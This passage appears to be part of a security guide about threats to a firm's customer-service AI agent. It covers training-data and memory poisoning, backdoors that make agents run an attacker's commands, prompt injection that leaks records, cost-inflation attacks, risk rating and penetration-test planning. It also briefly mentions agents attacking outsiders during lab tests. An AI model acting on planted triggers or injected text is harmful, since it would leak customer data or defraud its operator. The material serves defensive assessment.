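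Locking package versions works only if it covers every package, including those that other packages bring in. It also preserves old flaws, such as those in the firm's two-year-old PDF program. A firm that delays every update by a week will sometimes install a repair too late, given how quickly CrowdStrike saw attackers exploit new flaws. It would be sensible to delay ordinary updates but let a named person approve urgent repairs sooner.

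Signatures are most useful against impostors and stolen accounts. They can show that a package is unaltered and came from a particular publisher. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software, points out that many people wrongly take this to mean that the code does what the publisher claims.

Safetensors is the usual alternative to pickle. It stores a model's numbers and a description of them, with no instructions for the loading program to carry out. If a model is available only in an older format, developers can load it on a separate machine with no credentials or internet connection. They can open attachments from strangers the same way. Isolation leaves malware with very little to steal, though it doesn't prove that a file is safe.

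Agent add-ons often have weaker protection. An MCP server published on npm can have provenance, as Red Hat's apparently did, so SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* goes too far in arguing that AI agents' add-ons have none of the controls npm took fifteen years to acquire. Its argument is much stronger for remote servers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67 per cent of the MCP servers in the Ox study ran on machines controlled by their publishers, so outsiders couldn't verify the code.

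Suppose the example firm replaces the courier's tracking page with the courier's remote MCP server. The lead developer approves one tool, which takes a parcel number and returns a delivery date. A month later, the publisher changes the tool's description to list the customer's name and address as additional inputs. The firm has installed nothing new and no credential has changed, but the model receives the new description and may well start sending the extra data.

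The firm can catch this by saving the description and list of inputs at approval, comparing them each time the agent connects, and blocking the tool if they differ. The comparison won't detect a change in the code behind an unchanged description. The courier, or someone who has broken into its server, could start storing every parcel number or put instructions for the agent in the delivery dates. If the publisher offers a local version, the firm can run a fixed copy in isolation. Otherwise it should assume the tool may change at any time and have its own program pass on only the parcel number.

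## Sabotage, disruption and theft of computing time

An attacker can harm the example firm by making the agent's results wrong, stopping the agent from working, or making the firm pay for computing it doesn't want, even if he steals no records and obtains no refund. A dishonest competitor might prefer to make the results wrong, while an extortionist might prefer to stop the agent. Unwanted computing charges are often a by-product of another crime, when a thief sells access to the firm's model account.

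### Poisoned training data

A developer first trains a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web (pretraining), and then on smaller sets of chosen examples that turn it into a useful assistant (post-training). Poisoning means planting material in this data to change what the model does. An attacker may be able to do this by publishing text on the web and waiting for the developer to collect it, without access to the developer's machines.

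Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, usually when the input contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, to poison a model. That would make large models hard to poison, since they train on far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text.

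The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured the result by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of 50 as a success.

One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 raised the score by more than 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If an attacker had needed 0.1 per cent, as previously assumed, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

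This doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt a commercial assistant. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it survives realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The leading commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters.

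### Follow-up studies in 2026

An attacker must also get documents past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in training data. The researchers found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages in a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that a planted comment would reach the training data from about 0.13 per cent of all pages.

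At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. They assume the attacker can post on every page with comments, but moderators and login requirements would make this harder.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run an attacker's command, survives post-training. They poisoned the pretraining data of three small models, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The rate per try could therefore be as low as 8 per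 cent, which is still enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up often.

That result was for a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place in the agent's input, the success rate was 10.5 per cent. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on these tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent.

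The attack also needed far more documents than the gibberish backdoor. In this experiment, 0.1 per cent of the data was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

Studies conflict on how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and found that larger models kept less of it after post-training. The planted behaviours and the training differed between the studies, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters, so neither trend is a safe guide to a commercial model.

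Attackers can also poison the post-training data, where each example has more influence. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor created by poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2 per cent) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor worked more than 90 per cent of the time, but a later round of clean training on preferred answers deactivated it. The same kind of training barely affected the backdoor in the agents that Hu and colleagues built.

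The example firm rents its model and can't inspect the training data. It can still limit what a backdoor could do, because any hidden behaviour has to use the same tools as the model's other behaviour and is subject to the same fixed limits.

### Poisoned documents and memory

The supplier's document library is a much easier target than the model's training data, because a change to the library can affect the next reply. Suppose somebody edits a document to shorten a kettle's warranty from two years to one. The agent retrieves the document and tells a customer with an eighteen-month-old kettle that she must pay for the repair.

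The altered document contains no instruction, so this isn't prompt injection, and a detector for injected commands wouldn't flag it. The model would be working as intended when it repeated what the document says. The attacker only has to make sure that the agent retrieves his version, for instance by including words that customers often use in complaints.

The agent's memory can carry a false statement from one exchange to another. If the firm keeps each customer's notes separate, a fraudster can mainly mislead the agent about his own case, perhaps with a note that a manager has already approved his refund. Shared notes are more dangerous because a false note that the supplier has recalled a kettle could lead to refunds for everyone who owns one.

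Defences against prompt injection cover only part of this problem, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memories. A firm could also check each note before the agent saves it, but in tests reported in *MemPoison* (2026), such checks were much less effective against attacks more complex than a plain falsehood. Some of these attacks spread the harmful content over several notes, and others take effect only in a particular situation.

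The highest published success rates warrant some caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier attack whose developers reported getting malicious records into memory more than 95 per cent of the time, but had tested it largely under idealised conditions.

### The ByteDance intern

Insiders can interfere with training directly. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a model-training project. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the intern worked on the advertising technology team. Futurism quotes ByteDance as saying that the interference affected a research project but not its commercial projects, online business or large models.

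The more dramatic details are unconfirmed. Online posts claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips that train models, and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), but the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) puts the damage at 10 million dollars. Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* describes another claim, that the intern used malware connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as an online rumour.

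ByteDance had reason to play down the losses, but even by its own account, an intern had enough access to disrupt a model's training.

### Wrong outputs in industrial systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as the gates of a dam or the pumps of a wastewater plant. An AI system's mistake in such a setting can injure people. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* explains how operators can reduce this danger. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote it with seven other agencies, including the American NSA. The NSA (2025) announced the guidance on 3 December 2025.

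At a waterworks where a model decides how much of a treatment chemical to add, an attacker could falsify the sensor readings and cause the model to triple the dose. If the model's output controls the pump directly, the plant may deliver unsafe water before an operator notices.

A fixed limit in the pump's controller would prevent this by rejecting the dose whatever the model recommended. The plant could then switch to conventional automation or manual control. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to decide beforehand which results should trigger such a switch. A second sensor that the model doesn't use would help staff discover that the first readings were false.

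The agencies also want a person involved in important decisions, and they think language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. But problems can escalate faster than an operator can react, and people who rely on AI every day may forget how to run the plant without it. If a plant counts on manual control, its operators therefore have to practise it.

The guidance also recommends sending data out of the industrial network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. An attacker who took over the model could still use it to give bad advice, but couldn't operate the pumps through this connection.

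### Stopping the service

An attacker can flood an AI system with traffic, as Anonymous Sudan claimed to have done to ChatGPT, but this requires many machines or a rented attack tool and is easy to notice. An attacker can also send a few requests that take a lot of computation to answer.

Agents are vulnerable to this because the program usually sends the whole context to the model at each step. If a tool returns a long text, the model processes it again on every later call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input. With N calls, a starting context of P tokens and T tokens from each tool result, it is:

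N × P + N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 × T

Suppose the example agent normally makes three model calls per email, starting with 2,000 tokens and adding a 500-token tool result after each call. Each call rereads all earlier results, so the agent processes 3 × 2,000 + 3 × 500 = 7,500 input tokens. If the firm uses the courier's MCP server, an attacker who controls that server could return 5,000 tokens each time and keep suggesting another check. After twenty calls, the agent would have processed 20 × 2,000 + 190 × 5,000 = 990,000 input tokens. Thirty-eight such exchanges would use slightly more input than a normal day's 5,000 emails. If the model provider limits how much the firm can process per minute, ordinary customers would have to wait.

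Such an attack can be hard to notice because the agent may still finish its task. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes long chains of tool calls that increase the cost while the final answer stays correct. For example, an agent might correctly tell a customer when her parcel will arrive, but the firm would pay far too much for the reply.

Attackers can also threaten the buildings where models run. *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, cites a WIRED report that Iran had threatened to strike American AI data centres in the Middle East. It also cites a Fox 59 report that somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data centre, leaving a note opposing data centres. Neither report describes a confirmed attack on a data centre. The example firm can't protect its provider's buildings, but it can ask whether the provider would serve it from another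 region if its usual region became unavailable.

### Making the owner pay

A denial-of-wallet attack is meant to run up the victim's bill. Zhang and colleagues ran 243 tests on six model families and calculated costs from the providers' listed prices. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session. If 500 of the example firm's daily emails each triggered a session at the higher price, the firm would pay $1,700 a day for them instead of at most $12.50.

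A spending limit is the obvious defence, but it can interrupt legitimate work. With a fixed limit of ten cents per session, an agent completed 13 of 24 legitimate tasks. When Zhang and colleagues allowed further spending only if the agent was making progress, it completed 22. A single limit for the whole firm also lets an attacker stop the service for everybody by using it up.

Thieves can also use a stolen credential to call the model directly, which CrowdStrike calls LLMjacking. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker had a long-term key to a company's cloud account. The first requests to the models failed, partly because nobody had submitted a form that the cloud service required. The attacker created temporary credentials with administrator rights and probably used them to submit the form.

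The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began to throttle them. Because the requests varied greatly in length and went to many models, CrowdStrike thinks most of them probably came from people who were buying access to the stolen account from the attacker. Others were tiny test messages, apparently sent to check that the service was still working.

CrowdStrike says the attack had a large financial impact but gives no amount. An assessor can estimate the bill for such an attack by multiplying the number of input and output tokens by their prices. The table assumes 200,000 successful requests at invented prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A real estimate should use the provider's current prices.

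| Tokens per request | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in, 100 out | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| 2,000 in, 500 out | $1,200 | $1,500 | $2,700 |
| 10,000 in, 1,000 out | $6,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |

The actual bill for those two minutes may have been lower, because many requests produced errors and the test messages used very few tokens. But without throttling, an hour at the middle rate would have cost $81,000. That is within the range of $10,000 to more than $100,000 that CrowdStrike gives for hijacked cloud computing in general, including cryptocurrency mining.

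THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) mentions that attackers can also exhaust the owner's quotas and disrupt operations, even when they take no ordinary business data. At the example firm, a thief with the model access key could use up the agent's allowance and leave customers without replies.

### Why sabotage is hard to notice

Customers soon complain about an outage, and attacks that run up computing charges eventually show up in the bill. Data theft can go unnoticed for months, but it may leave unusual downloads in the logs, and an extortionist will tell the victim about it. Sabotaged answers are harder to detect because they arrive on time from the usual source and look like any other answer, so only someone who knows the correct answer can tell that something is wrong.

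If the altered warranty document affects 20 of the agent's 5,000 daily replies, and an employee checks 50 replies at random each day, she has about an 18 per cent chance per day of seeing at least one false reply. To detect the attack, she would also have to know the real warranty terms and suspect tampering rather than an ordinary language model mistake. Customers are unlikely to report the problem, since most will believe what the firm tells them.

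The firm could instead ask the agent the same questions every morning and compare its replies with known answers. This would quickly reveal the false warranty if one of the questions covered that kettle, but it probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because nobody at the firm would know the trigger. The firm should also record which version of each document the agent used for each reply. Otherwise, even after correcting the warranty, it couldn't tell which customers had paid for repairs that should have been free.

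## Rating the threats: a worked assessment

An email could make the example firm's agent leak customer records, a flood of traffic could stop it from answering, and a poisoned package could steal its payment key. The firm can't guard equally well against everything, so an assessor has to estimate which threats matter most. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) describes how to do this. It predates language-model agents, but its steps work for any kind of system.

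### The steps

The assessor first writes down what decision the assessment is for, what it covers and how long it should hold. Here, the firm wants to know which threats to its email agent it should test first, and the estimates are for the next twelve months. The assessor then works through each threat in the same order. For a leak of records by email, the steps look like this:

1. Threat source: a criminal who wants customer records to sell. The assessor considers his aims, his abilities and whether he would choose this firm.
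2. Threat event: he sends text that leads the agent to look up other customers and email him their records.
3. Weakness: the agent can write to any address. It also has to read mail from strangers, which the firm can't change without giving up the service.
4. Likelihood: NIST splits this into the chance that somebody tries and the chance that an attempt does harm. Somebody will almost certainly try, so the assessor estimates the number of attempts in a year.
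5. Impact: the assessor adds up what a success would cost, including losses that are easy to miss, such as customers who leave.
6. Uncertainty: the assessor gives a range for each estimate and the reasons for it.

The starting point affects what an assessor finds. An assessor who begins with attackers will soon think of malicious emails, while one who begins with the payment key and asks what could reach it is more likely to notice that every package on the server can read it. NIST therefore suggests going through the system a second time from a different starting point.

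### Three threats in euros

All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Threat | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the agent leak records | 40 | 5% per attempt | €300,000 | €600,000 |
| A compromised component steals records and credentials | Not estimated separately | 5% a year | €2 million | €100,000 |
| Hacktivists cause an outage | 2 | 25% per attempt | €40,000 | €20,000 |

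The 40 serious attempts are emails written to get records out of the agent, not spam or idle experiments. The 300,000 euros might consist of 60,000 for an investigation, 90,000 for lawyers and notifying customers, and 150,000 for compensation and lost sales.

The expected loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the loss per success. For the email attack, 40 attempts with a 5% chance of success give two expected successes, which would cost 600,000 euros. This is an average, so the firm might lose nothing in one year and 1.2 million euros in the next. The chance that all 40 attempts fail is 0.95^40, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one leak.

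The 5 per cent is a guess. If the true rate is between 1 and 10 per cent, the expected loss is between 120,000 and 1.2 million euros, and the chance of at least one leak is between 33 and 99 per cent. The assessor should give management the whole range.

### What could change the order

The expected loss from the email attack is six times that from a compromised component. Each estimate is a product, so the email attack would fall to second place if any one of its inputs were less than a sixth of the assumed value. The assessor therefore has to consider which input could be that wrong.

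The firm can check the number of attempts against its own mail, and it is unlikely to find seven where it expected 40. The success rate is much less certain. The email attack would no longer rank first if that rate were below 0.83 per cent, which is only just outside the assumed range. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, some models had rates above 0.83 per cent and others had rates below it. By contrast, a compromised component would rank first only if its yearly chance reached 30 per cent. Smaller errors in both estimates could together reverse the ranking. With a 2 per cent success rate for emails and a 15 per cent chance of a compromised component, the expected losses would be 240,000 euros from the email attack and 300,000 euros from the component.

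The component needs a separate judgement wherever it ranks, because its expected loss of 100,000 euros is an average that no year would match. On these assumptions, the firm would lose nothing from it in nineteen years out of twenty and 2 million euros in the other. The email attack would have to succeed seven times in a year to cost as much, and the chance of that is about 0.3 per cent. The component is therefore roughly fifteen times as likely as the email attack to cost the firm 2 million euros in a year.

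If the firm has 1.5 million euros in reserve, it could survive an ordinary year of email leaks but perhaps not one compromised component. A twenty-year average doesn't show whether a single large loss would bankrupt the firm in the third year. Management has to decide whether to insure against the large loss or reduce it, for instance by letting the agent's server reach only recent customers' records.

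### Low, medium and high

Many firms use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a category for likelihood with one for impact. Suppose the example firm rates a yearly chance below 10 per cent as low and one above 50 per cent as high. It rates a loss below 50,000 euros as low and one above 500,000 euros as high. The last row shows a larger version of the component threat.

| Threat | Chance of at least one a year | Loss per success | Matrix rating | Expected loss a year |
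|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak by email | 87%, high | €300,000, medium | High | €600,000 |
| Compromised component | 5%, low | €2 million, high | Medium | €100,000 |
| Outage | 44%, medium | €40,000, low | Low | €20,000 |
| Compromised component, larger loss | 5%, low | €20 million, high | Medium | €1 million |

The matrix puts the first three threats in the same order as before, but it gives the same rating to losses of 2 million and 20 million euros. It can also put threats in the wrong order. An event with a 60 per cent chance of costing 60,000 euros would rate high, although its expected loss is only 36,000 euros, while a threat with an expected loss of a million euros rates medium. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with an older example about leaking fuel.

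The fuel example comes from Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he pointed out that national and international standards had encouraged their use, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. He also argued that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds them useful for keeping a workshop focused and showing managers the main risks at a glance. In a later reply to the critics, Talbot objects that their studies judge a poorly defined matrix without the information people would normally put into it.

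The figure of 600,000 euros can mislead as well, because it looks more exact than "high" but is three guesses multiplied together. NIST warns that a numerical assessment is much less rigorous when it contains hidden subjective judgements, and that it may not be worth the effort. In favour of numbers, the FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* points out that companies already measure credit and market risks in money, and have to divide their capital among all their risks. The institute promotes numerical methods, but its argument is sound. If restricting the agent's outgoing mail cut the success rate from 5 to 1 per cent, the firm would save an expected 480,000 euros a year. It could compare that saving with the cost of the change, which it couldn't do with a move from "high" to "medium".

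A risk matrix is good enough for a first sorting of thirty threats. A rough calculation is better for deciding which of a few threats to spend money on, provided it shows the guesses and their ranges.

Categories can also help with attacks that need several steps. *MATRA* (2026), a method for rating threats to agents, assumes that an attacker takes the easiest route at each step and that the hardest step limits the whole attack. To steal records by email, an attacker has to get text to the model, make it look up a customer and have the record sent to him. If the likelihoods of these steps are high, moderate and high, the whole attack is rated moderate. Allowing the agent to send email only to the customer's address on file might reduce the last step, and so the whole attack, to low. But the rule can overstate the likelihood of long attacks. Three independent steps with a 50 per cent chance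 each have a combined chance of 12.5 per cent, but the rule rates them no lower than a single step.

### Vulnerability scores

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) from FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident-response teams, rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. The published number is normally the base score, which assumes the worst about attackers and the place where the software runs. The firm's outdated PDF program might therefore score 9 whether it opens strangers' attachments all day or sits unused on a spare machine. Users can adjust the score for their own situation, but Rapid7 (2023), a security company, observes that this takes time and money that organisations may prefer to spend elsewhere. It also stresses that nobody should use the base score alone to assess risk.

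OWASP has adapted CVSS for agents in a system called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, introduced the current draft in March. The formula is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F ÷ 10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features of the agent such as autonomy, access to tools and memory. T depends on whether attackers already use the weakness, and M on how good the safeguards are.

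Suppose the leak by email has a CVSS score of 6.5. The example agent scores 1 each for acting without approval, letting ordinary language control its tools and keeping a long-term memory. It scores 0.5 for each of four other features and 0 for the remaining three, so F is 5. T is 0.97 if someone has publicly demonstrated the attack. With weak safeguards, M is 1 and the score is 6.5 + 3.5 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 8.2, which is high. With partial safeguards, M is 0.83 and the score falls to 6.8, which is medium, so the category here depends on how the assessor judges the safeguards.

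OWASP advises against averaging these scores or ranking threats by small differences within a category, because the steps on the scale aren't equal. The same objection applies to OWASP's own formula, which adds up ten three-level ratings. OWASP also describes the lowest value of M, 0.67, as provisional until organisations report how well safeguards work in practice.

The method helps with planning repairs because, when a minor flaw scores high mainly because of what the agent can do, OWASP recommends restricting the agent before spending effort on the flaw. But neither CVSS nor AIVSS takes inputs such as 40 attempts a year or 300,000 euros. They rate how severe a weakness is, and the firm still has to estimate its probable cost.

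### Where the estimates come from

The firm's own records are the best source for the number of attempts. If an employee reads three months of suspicious emails and finds ten serious attempts, that suggests 40 a year. But such a small count is consistent with anything from about 19 to 74 a year, even if attacks arrive at a steady rate, and the employee may have missed some.

Incident databases and published cases are more useful for estimating impact than likelihood. They show what attackers have done and sometimes what the attacks cost, but they seldom show how many similar firms were unaffected, so assessors can't use them to estimate the yearly probability of an attack.

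Tests can measure the success rate, so the assessor should revise the 5 per cent once the firm has tested its own agent. Until then, and for events as rare as a compromised component, the assessor has to ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a structured way to do this. Experts separately estimate how often attackers try, how likely each necessary step is to succeed and how much damage follows, and they link their estimates to evidence such as benchmark results. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks a value for each input from the experts' ranges and calculates the loss, producing a spread of possible losses. The simulation accounts for the uncertainty the experts expressed, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

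People also influence one another's estimates. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to including security in a company's overall risk management, recommends collecting individual opinions, for instance by the Delphi technique. Each expert answers privately, sees the others' answers and reasons without names, and may then revise. At the example firm, the lead developer might say 1 per cent, an outside tester 5 and the head of customer service 10. Their reasons would be more useful than the average of their answers. NIST also warns against giving too much weight to whatever people have read about recently, so the week after a report of a new worm is a bad time to estimate the risk from components.

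### Common errors

The 87 per cent chance of a leak assumes that the attempts are independent, which they probably aren't. Attackers copy one another, and a text that works once may work again. In the extreme case, all 40 attackers use the same text, which has a 5 per cent chance of working on this agent. The expected loss is still 600,000 euros, but the chance of any leak falls to 5 per cent, and the loss in a bad year rises to 12 million euros unless somebody stops the attacks early. The email threat would then be a rare large loss too. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which proposes a formula for the risk left in an agent after its safeguards, also treats its main inputs as independent and lists this among the problems still to solve.

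Another error is to copy somebody else's rate. If the assessor used the competition's 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, the expected loss from email would be 60,000 euros, and components would come first. But the example firm may use a different model, and its attackers may be more or less persistent. The two rates may also measure different things. If ten different emails each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 5 per cent.

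Assessors also sometimes count a security product's alerts as attacks. If a detector wrongly flags one email in 200, the firm gets 25 false alerts a day, or 9,125 a year. Entering that number in place of the 40 attempts would produce an expected loss of about 137 million euros.

### Choosing what to test first

The firm can start with the threat that has the largest expected loss, but it should also consider what it could learn from a test. NIST notes that a risk assessment can help determine which tests to run and how rigorous they should be.

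The email leak comes first because it has the highest expected loss and testers can measure its most uncertain input, the success rate. They should also try the refund tool in the same test, because attackers who can no longer steal records may turn to fraud.

The compromised component comes second. Testers can put a harmless program on the server in place of a malicious package and see which records and keys it can reach. That would improve the estimate of 2 million euros and might show how to reduce it, although no test of the firm's systems can show how often its suppliers will be hacked.

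The outage comes last. Testing with a realistic flood of traffic could cut off customers, and the expected loss is only 20,000 euros a year, so the firm can begin by asking its server host how it handles such attacks.

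## Planning and authorising a penetration test

The top threat in the example firm's assessment was a leak of customer records by email, so the firm now wants testers to attempt one. Before the test starts, the firm and the testers have to agree on the test's goals and what the testers may do. Testers call the written agreement the rules of engagement. Scarfone and colleagues provide a template that covers people, dates, permitted and forbidden actions, and signatures, and almost all of it applies to testing an agent.

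### The question, the scope and the attacker

The firm could ask the testers to find out whether a stranger who can only send email can obtain another customer's record, or a refund for an order that never existed. Two weeks of testing can produce useful evidence on this, and the result can replace the guessed success rate of 5 per cent. "Is our agent secure?" is a poor question for a test, because no number of failed attacks would show that it is. Testers given a narrow question may ignore other problems, such as false warranty terms, so the firm can ask them to report anything else they notice without spending time on it.

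The plan should list each system on the map of the agent's connections and whether the testers may attack it. Scarfone and colleagues also want forbidden systems listed by name, so that nobody assumes they may attack a system because the plan leaves it out. A wide scope is more likely to reveal weaknesses that are serious only in combination, while a narrow scope leaves more time for each system and usually needs fewer permissions.

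The firm also needs to decide whether the testers will act as outsiders or insiders. Outsiders start with the firm's public email address, while insiders start with whatever access an employee or a malicious package would have. Testing as an insider shows how much damage could follow a break-in, but not how likely a break-in is. If the same people will do both tests, they should do the outside test first, because they can't forget what they learned inside. The example firm will test from the outside first and from a compromised component later.

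### What the testers and the staff know

Suppose the testers have ten days and can make 60 attempts a day. If they spend the first four days working out which tools the agent has, they can make 360 attempts. If the firm gives them the system prompt, tool list and data-flow diagram on the first morning, they can make 600 and target rules that only the system prompt enforces.

Testers who know nothing about the system give a better idea of what an outsider would notice. Someone who has read the system prompt may find an attack that an outsider would discover only by luck, which could lead the firm to overestimate the risk. But a fraudster can write to the agent for months, and giving testers information partly makes up for their shorter time. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the documents for the first two days, then hand them over and record which findings came before the handover.

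The firm must also decide whether to tell its staff about the test. In a covert test, senior management knows but the IT staff don't, so the test shows whether they notice an attack and how they respond. Scarfone and colleagues warn that covert tests leave many weaknesses undiscovered, and that they take longer and cost more because the testers have to avoid attention. Somebody also has to be ready to step in before the staff report the test to the police. The example firm isn't testing its staff's alertness, so it tells them.

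### Live system or copy

A successful attack on the live system would send a real customer's data to a tester. The attack text might also stay in the agent's memory and influence its replies after the test. Testing a copy of the system with invented customers avoids both problems and lets the testers be much less cautious.

However, a copy may differ from the original in a way that changes the test's result. The live agent's database account can read all 200,000 records. If the developers give the copy a new account that can read only the record of the customer writing to it, every attempt to steal another customer's record will fail, and the firm will wrongly conclude that the live agent is safe. A copy with an empty memory may also behave differently from a live agent that has stored months of notes.

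Before the test, someone should compare the copy's permissions, system prompts, model versions and tool code with those of the live system. This means reading the live system's settings without attacking it. Scarfone and colleagues call this an examination, consider it much less risky than a test, and recommend combining the two methods. If the copy and the live system still differ in an important way, the firm may need a small, closely supervised test on the live system.

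The firm already has a test copy from the spring, but it shouldn't use that copy until it knows which credentials are on it. The attacker at Chainstack used credentials found along the way to get from a forgotten test system to the live one. Building a new copy is safer, provided the developers give it no live credentials.

### Dates, stopping rules and contacts

The test shouldn't coincide with an upgrade, because it would then be unclear which version the results apply to. If the firm rents its model, it should ask the provider whether any changes are planned during the test and fix the model version if possible. Testing a live system at night disrupts fewer customers, but the people who could repair any damage may be asleep. A copy of the system can be tested during office hours if it has its own account with the model provider. If it shares the live system's account, hundreds of test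 attempts could use up the live agent's allowance, and the provider might suspend the account for apparent misuse.

The plan should define when testers must stop, both for safety and because the test is complete. They should stop immediately if an email leaves the test system, if they see a real customer's data, or if they find traces of a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers resume only with approval, so the plan must name who can give it. Software should enforce the most important limits, especially since AI agents have attacked outsiders during laboratories' own tests.

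To estimate how often an attack succeeds, the testers should complete a number of attempts agreed beforehand. If a tester obtains a record on the third attempt and stops, the firm won't know whether such attacks work one time in three or one time in a hundred. If the firm only wants to know whether the attack is possible, the test can end at the first success, which saves money.

Each side names an emergency contact and a deputy, and at least one person from each side must be reachable whenever testing is under way. The firm's contact needs the authority to switch the system off. The testers also provide the internet addresses of their machines so that staff can tell the test from a real attack. If the testers find a critical weakness, such as a key on the test copy that gives access to the live payment account, they should report it immediately rather than wait for the final report.

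### Handling what the testers find

A text that reliably extracts records from the copy will probably work on the live agent until the developers fix the agent. The firm should protect such texts as carefully as its payment key, by encrypting them and letting only a few people read them. The testers should also say which outside AI services they use, because those services may receive the findings.

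Deleting everything soon after the test leaves less for a thief to steal, but the firm will need the exact texts to check its repairs. It can keep those texts and have the testers delete their copies after delivering the report. If real customer data turns up despite the precautions, the testers should record where they found it and save as little of it as possible.

### Whose permission the firm needs

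The firm can authorise attacks only on what it controls. Scarfone and colleagues explain that if another organisation's network houses some of the systems, its owner usually has to consent in writing. The example agent depends on at least five outside parties, but the copy can replace three of them:

| Part of the agent | Controlled by | Live system | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, settings and records | Example firm | Management's signature | Management's signature |
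| Servers | Server host | Host's testing terms or written consent | Same |
| Model | Model provider | Provider's terms or written consent | Same |
| Refunds | Payment service | Written consent | Stand-in that pays nothing |
| Warranty documents | Supplier | Written consent | Invented documents |
| Tracking pages | Courier | Written consent | Imitation pages |

The same method works for a remote MCP server. The firm can't let testers break into the courier's server, but it can build an imitation that returns malicious results and see how its own agent responds.

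For years, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have let cloud customers test the systems they rent without asking first, as long as they follow published rules. This permission doesn't cover the provider's own infrastructure or other customers' systems, and a simulated flood of traffic needs separate arrangements. The firm should read the current terms shortly before the test and keep a dated copy.

Permission from the model provider is easier to overlook, because the testers are attacking the firm's agent and not the provider. But every attack text passes through the provider's model and may look like misuse. OpenAI invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities under the rules of its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws in OpenAI's own systems. That invitation doesn't clearly allow a customer to send 600 injection attempts through its own agent. The firm should write to its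 provider to ask for permission, stating the account, the dates and the kind of test.

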